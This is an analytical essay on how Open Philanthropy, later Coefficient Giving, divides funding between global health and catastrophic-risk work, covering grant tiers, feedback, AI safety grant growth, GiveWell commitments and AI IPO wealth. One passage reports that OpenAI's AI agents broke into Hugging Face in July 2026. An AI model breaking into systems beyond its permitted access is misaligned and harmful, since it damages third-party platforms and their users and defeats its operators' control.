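Oehlsen named three quantities that anyone comparing animal and human grants would have to estimate: an animal's moral weight, its welfare range (including whether bad experiences are worse than good ones are good), and the difference between the number of people and the number of chickens that a typical extra grant affects. Her team based its lower moral weights partly on earlier work by Luke Muehlhauser, and used a much narrower welfare range than the analysis behind Simnegar's figures implied. It also thought the next animal grant was only about a fifth as cost-effective as the average past campaign in that analysis. She declined to publish exact numbers because her team was very unsure of them, so outsiders cannot check her estimate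 of the gap between animal and human grants.

### Ranking grants that might prevent a catastrophe

GCR staff sort grants into five tiers, with tier 1 the best and tier 5 the lowest they are willing to fund. In principle, they could instead divide a grant's reduction in catastrophic risk by its cost and set a bar, as GHW does.

The tiers date from the months after FTX collapsed, when Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments. Karnofsky (2023) explained how his team set a higher bar in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Team leaders ranked nearly all the grants they had made over the previous 18 months, along with some by funders associated with FTX, and Karnofsky merged their lists. The basic rule was to rank one grant above another if Open Philanthropy would choose it when it could make only one of the two. Staff used rough estimates of impact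 and their own intuitions.

They then worked out what they could afford. They assumed that longtermist work would receive 30% to 50% of available funding and that they would spend this capital over 20 to 50 years. With a 5% real return, spending about 8% of the initial capital each year would exhaust it in 20 years, and spending 5.5% would exhaust it in 50. Karnofsky's team decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and to fund tier 5 grants under certain conditions, such as when a grant would not take long to investigate. By value, about 40% of the grants from those 18 months would have qualified outright, and another 30% would have qualified under the conditions.

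Karnofsky accepted that estimating value per dollar would be better in theory. He had tried it and seen others try, but the results had never convinced him enough to override his informal judgement. He thought making good estimates would take time better spent finding and evaluating grants.

Expected budgets influence the bar in both portfolios, but only GHW's bar can be stated as a price. In the other portfolio, "tier 4" means at least as good as certain past grants, which staff know but most outsiders don't. Some readers of Karnofsky's post asked him to publish the ranking. One argued that charity founders can more easily predict whether a global health project will get funding than whether a biosecurity project will. Another replied that readers would treat a judgment of one grant as a judgment of the whole organisation. That is a fair worry about publishing names, but it doesn't help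 applicants who want to know what tier 4 requires.

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, had described a similar contrast two years earlier, in 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021). She said the longtermist team was trying to be "the best utilitarian philosophers they can be", and the near-termist team the best utilitarian economists. The near-termists used numerical estimates far more. They could choose from hundreds of causes, such as air pollution in India, and calculate how many lives work on each would improve per dollar. Longtermists had picked causes in which perhaps ten people worked, and spent much of their effort persuading others that the problem was worth working on.

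### How much feedback matters

Berger thought that these differences in method also affected results. He said in the 80,000 Hours interview that funding for campaigns against caging hens had grown more than tenfold because funders could see the early campaigns working. Feedback can also reveal failure. If the American prison population had been growing after five years of grants for criminal justice reform, Open Philanthropy would have had reason to doubt those grants. He did not think any one such lesson necessarily made a grant ten times better, but he suspected that together they were worth more than people assumed.

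Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing Berger, pointed out that some longtermist work gets quick feedback too. Researchers who try to make existing AI models follow instructions more reliably can see whether they have succeeded. Berger agreed, called the work "awesome" and said that Cotra hoped to fund more of it. He remained much less keen on plans that require humanity to get everything right the first time.

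Wiblin's point weakens the argument for favouring GHW as a whole because of feedback, since some AI safety grants offer more feedback than some basic science grants. But the feedback from those AI safety grants concerns a narrower question than the one GCR staff ask. A company that stops buying eggs from caged hens has achieved much of the campaign's aim, whereas fixing a current AI model reduces the risk of catastrophe only if the fix, or something learned from it, carries over to more powerful systems.

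Cotra said that Open Philanthropy was starting to judge feedback separately from the broad worldviews. It might divide its giving into 10 or 20 buckets, estimate each one's cost-effectiveness in its own "native units", and then consider how good its feedback was and how easily staff might be deluding themselves. Improving vaccine manufacturing would do well on both counts, even as a longtermist project. It would do better than paying unproven people to study machine learning in the hope that they would go into AI safety. Staff would therefore want a stronger case for the machine learning grants by longtermist standards.

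Coefficient Giving considers GiveWell's feedback stronger than that in many other areas it funds, but its leaders still disagree about how much weight feedback deserves. Berger thinks GiveWell's safer and better-evidenced grants also add a little worldview diversification, while Reid thinks comparing the bars already accounts for these advantages.

### Malaria or AI safety

Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving has published an exchange rate between DALYs and reductions in catastrophic risk. Cotra did mention a rough estimate of $200 trillion per world saved for one longtermist option, research to speed up the response to new pathogens. She considered the estimate conservative and thought work on AI did more good per dollar. At $200 trillion per world, lowering the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points would cost $20 billion. Counting only the 8 billion people now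 alive, this would save 800,000 lives on average, at $25,000 each. GiveWell's charities could save a young child for about $6,000 to $7,000 in 2021, so malaria grants would save more lives per dollar. If preventing extinction also made possible the lives of 8 trillion future people, the cost of the pathogen research would fall to about $25 a life, less than that of malaria grants.

A malaria grant has to meet a bar in dollars per DALY, while an AI safety grant has to rank high enough among other attempts to prevent a catastrophe. A calculation like the GHW formula cannot decide between them, because the choice depends on how many future people a donor counts and how far she trusts the estimate of risk, and the formula provides neither.

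## What the division did to AI safety funding

AI safety had its own leaders, budget and standard for judging grants, so it did not compete directly with global health programmes such as bed net distribution. A programme officer who wanted to fund a summer course for future safety researchers had to argue that it was a better use of money than other ways of protecting the long-run future. She did not have to estimate how many DALYs it would avert per dollar, which nobody could have done credibly. But if she ran out of money while good proposals were still arriving, she could not automatically draw on money meant for weaker health grants.

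Berger dates the first AI safety grants to 2015, a year before Karnofsky published the case for worldview diversification and three years before he planned the buckets. The division therefore did not start the work, but it let staff continue for years with few results to show. The 2021 label came six years after the first grants and did not create this protection.

Berger recalled that the early money went mainly to training programmes and young research centres, and felt "highly speculative at the time". In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project of some students connected with Stanford, which became the training programme ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS). It began with a cohort of five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 scholars each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.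 (Berger disclosed that his wife joined its staff in December 2025.) MATS accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, some of whom would probably have entered the field anyway, and the number of people in the field is only an indirect sign of how much safer AI has become, so a GHW grant with evidence like this would have been hard to score at all.

Whether the division helped AI safety depends on how Open Philanthropy would have chosen grants without it. If it had judged every grant by measured gains in health and income, it would probably have made few AI grants. Judging every grant by its effect on the far future might instead have given AI safety priority for nearly all the money.

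### When money was the limit

A separate budget could hold AI safety back only if the team had a use for more money, and in 2021 a larger share would mostly have gone unspent. In the 2021 podcast interview, Berger said that the longtermist team was "significantly underspending its budget" because it did not know where to put the money. He was arguing for his own portfolio at the time, and he was talking about all longtermist work, not only AI. But he gave much the same account in 2026, when he was responsible for both portfolios, saying that a lack of talent and strategic clarity had held back the early AI work.

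After FTX collapsed, Karnofsky's team paused most new commitments and then set a higher bar for grants. With a larger share of Open Philanthropy's money, it could have funded more of the grants that now fell short. However, GHW also raised its bar in 2023, so moving money to AI would have meant giving up better health grants than before.

By early 2025, more capable AI models had made safety experiments easier. Berger wrote that the main limits on technical AI safety were now funding and talent, no longer a shortage of useful research approaches. The technical team published a detailed call for proposals and changed its approval process. In 2025 it made over 200 grants worth $157 million, up from $46 million the year before.

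This doesn't prove that the team's budget had been too small. Berger was describing a shortage in the field, and a funder with too few grantmakers can leave a field short of money even when the funder itself has plenty. But he acknowledged that the organisation still faced "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", even though nearly every fund had a larger budget for 2026. He did not say which worldviews had lost out.

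By September 2026 the main constraint was staff time, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. More money can't quickly fix that, because some of the people Coefficient Giving wants to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. Cotra and two other long-serving AI strategists also left in 2025.

### How large the AI portfolio became

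The $157 million for technical safety in 2025 was part of more than $1 billion in total giving and excludes other AI work. The head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking has since published figures for a wider category that includes security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting, training and supporting people who work on the problem).

| Year | Technical AI safety alone | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
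|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | No comparable figure | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million by September |

The wider AI figures are commitments, which may cover several years of payments. They also may not include all AI work, because the category's description does not mention AI policy.

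Townsend, who had moved from Giving What We Can to Coefficient Giving's team on short AI timelines, wrote on the effective altruism forum that GHW had received $400 million in 2025. He was correcting someone who remembered a figure of about 10% of the GCR budget. If his number is right, GHW, Berger's side, received less than 40% of the giving that year, compared with more than half in 2021.

The division therefore did not fix the ratio between the portfolios. The AI and biosecurity commitments in the table come to $416 million for 2025, slightly more than GHW received. Together with GHW, they account for a little over $800 million of the $1 billion or more that the organisation directed. AI policy and forecasting may explain part of the rest, but these figures aren't enough to determine how much.

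### Two programmes for one movement

The division also affected grants to the effective altruism movement, which recruits people for both kinds of work. Until 2022, Open Philanthropy made these grants through one programme, which judged them by longtermist aims. A project that persuaded entrepreneurs to give to health charities could therefore have a weak case for funding even if it did a lot of good by GHW's standard.

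In *New Grantmaking Program*, Robinson (2022) announced a separate Global Health and Wellbeing programme with at least $10 million for its first year. Open Philanthropy did not expect to reduce its funding for longtermist community projects. The two programmes would operate independently but could share the cost of a grant that looked strong by both programmes' standards.

Robinson's example was Founders Pledge, which encourages entrepreneurs to donate. It also raised money for longtermist charities, but its effect on GHW charities alone was enough to justify a grant. Open Philanthropy had to create a second programme, with its own officer and budget, to fill the gap that the division had left on the GHW side.

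### Berger's change of mind

Berger worked on GHW for most of his career at the organisation. In the 2021 interview he said that the actions longtermists recommended tended to be bland or hard to defend as reliably good, and that he was much more excited about making people healthier and wealthier.

In his March 2026 letter, Berger wrote that he had always been glad his colleagues were working on AI risk, but had at first doubted that the work was as important or as tractable as they thought. For several years he half expected AI progress to slow down, but it continued each year. He now saw fast progress as the default, although he noted that such extrapolation can also drive financial bubbles. By September he was more emphatic, and *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) quoted him as saying that the early bets on AI had "aged really well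 and look quite prescient".

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a safety laboratory that Coefficient Giving had helped to start, to help analyse the attack. Berger said that this kind of expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

This is good evidence that his colleagues foresaw the problem. It is weaker evidence that their grants have made a catastrophe less likely, and Berger is judging his own organisation. But it does show one benefit of the division. Although the head of the larger portfolio doubted the AI work, his colleagues could fund it without first persuading him.

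### The 2026 surge in AI grants

In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could use more money later. By September the wider AI category was on track for nearly three times its 2025 total, with $352 million committed in August alone. Coefficient Giving said it was moving quickly because transformative AI might arrive within the next few years, and because new donors might soon bring a great deal of money, which organisations could use well only if they had already begun to grow.

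Redwood received $36 million in November 2025, and grantmakers later recommended more than $70 million in additional funding over two years. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The largest AI safety grant was for Resolution, a new non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving that works on rigorous methods for alignment (making AI systems act as people intend).

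Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* confirms the amount and divides it into a $108 million base and $52 million that depends on hiring and how much computing power the work needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation, and Coefficient Giving was the only funder at the start. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to the week of 10 July, about a month after Resolution was founded.

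Coefficient Giving had changed its rules to allow this speed. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The pace suits a team that thinks it may have only a few years, but it leaves less time to catch mistakes, and the results of the grants may not reveal them for a long time.

### The GiveWell commitments

GHW grew just as abruptly. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, a little over 10% of its planned giving. In July 2026 it raised this to $1 billion and halved the GHW bar. On 30 November it added $3.5 billion: $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). The total for 2026 to 2028 is $4.5 billion.

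Reid reported that Coefficient Giving had so far funded 30 GiveWell-recommended grants in 2026, worth about $373.4 million, or little more than a third of its commitment to GiveWell for that year. Comparisons of the two portfolios also need to distinguish money promised from money paid. Smith reported in September that Coefficient Giving would give away about $2 billion in 2026, but the AI commitments expected that year and the GiveWell commitment would together use all of that, leaving nothing for biosecurity, animals or science. Some of the promised money must therefore be paid after 2026.

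The organisation's largest single grant to date also went to bed nets. In August, Coefficient Giving provided $212 million of a $276 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation, and GiveWell paid the rest (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

### The dispute over displaced AI work

In *Eric Dalva's quick takes* on the effective altruism forum, Dalva objected to the July commitment, arguing that over ten years, donations to AI, biosecurity, American democracy and some other causes would do much more good than donations to global health.

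Another participant replied that the commitment might not come at the expense of those causes, because growth in Moskovitz's investments and the money expected from Anthropic gave Coefficient Giving far more to give than this. Someone else quoted Moskovitz as saying that he and his colleagues were "surging budgets in 2026 across all categories". Dalva said this made him much less opposed. None of the replies identified its writer as Coefficient Giving staff.

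The evidence from 2026 supports the replies, at least in the short run. AI commitments rose sharply that year, and the AI team was short of staff time. Coefficient Giving had also chosen GiveWell partly because delegating to it takes little administrative work, so giving the health money took little time from the people who assess AI grants.

Dalva's ten-year horizon makes the question harder, because a dollar spent on nets in 2026 can't pay for AI safety research in 2030, when more people may be able to do it. Coefficient Giving's July reasoning partly avoids this problem by treating GHW as a separate pot. Coefficient Giving expected that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for health and development giving. That is a reason to spend "a fixed pot of GHW funding" sooner, but it doesn't explain why the pot should be as large as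 it is. Dalva asked how the organisation splits its money across worldviews, and its current statement on worldview diversification gives no precise formula. Outsiders also have less information than before. One participant pointed out that Open Philanthropy used to publish its grants, while Coefficient Giving features only selected ones on its funds' pages.

### AI money for global health

The two portfolios increasingly depend on the same source of money. Smith cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger said spending a tenth of this each year would mean roughly $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends annually. The estimate covers all the new donors, and nobody knows how much of the money Coefficient Giving would direct.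 Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, pointed out in September that the money depended on the two listings.

Anthropic's IPO on 19 November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The company has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

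Health charities can't count on a particular share of this money. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the amount they can expect as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the fraction that goes to philanthropy soon, and the fraction of that which goes to global health and wellbeing. Coefficient Giving thought the total was as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero, and chose to spend early despite this uncertainty.

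*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a forum post from July, argues that AI wealth and short AI timelines now determine how much is spent on bed nets. Its author, who runs a fund that could benefit if money were spread more widely, expected the grant to do enormous good but worried that the two largest funders in effective altruism now depended on the same volatile source. Coefficient Giving has since offered to seed new Global Health and Wellbeing funds, partly so that the field relies less on any one funder. New funds would spread out the funding decisions, but a fall in AI shares could still hurt many of the donors at once.

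GHW has also begun to address AI. Its call for proposals on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI accepted applications until 21 August 2026, as Arizona State University told its researchers. The call's expected budget was at most 3% of the year's GiveWell commitment. The call extended GHW's own aims and did not make GHW a second source of general AI safety funding.

In October 2026 Coefficient Giving arranged for its AI and biosecurity investments to benefit global health. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies in these fields because some of the most important safety work happens at them. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), any shares Coefficient Giving receives from these investments will now go straight to the foundation as standard practice. The stated reason is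 to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work "credibly independent", since by default neither it nor Good Ventures will hold a financial interest in the companies it funds.

The foundation warned that the gift would not produce cash for some time and that its value was uncertain. The policy addresses the risk that a funder might recommend rules that raise the value of its own shares. It doesn't address the broader conflict of interest, because donors who made their fortunes at AI companies can still fund AI policy grants. When Smith mentioned the impression that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger replied that it was "definitely not" and that it did not have the same personal stakes as the companies' leaders.
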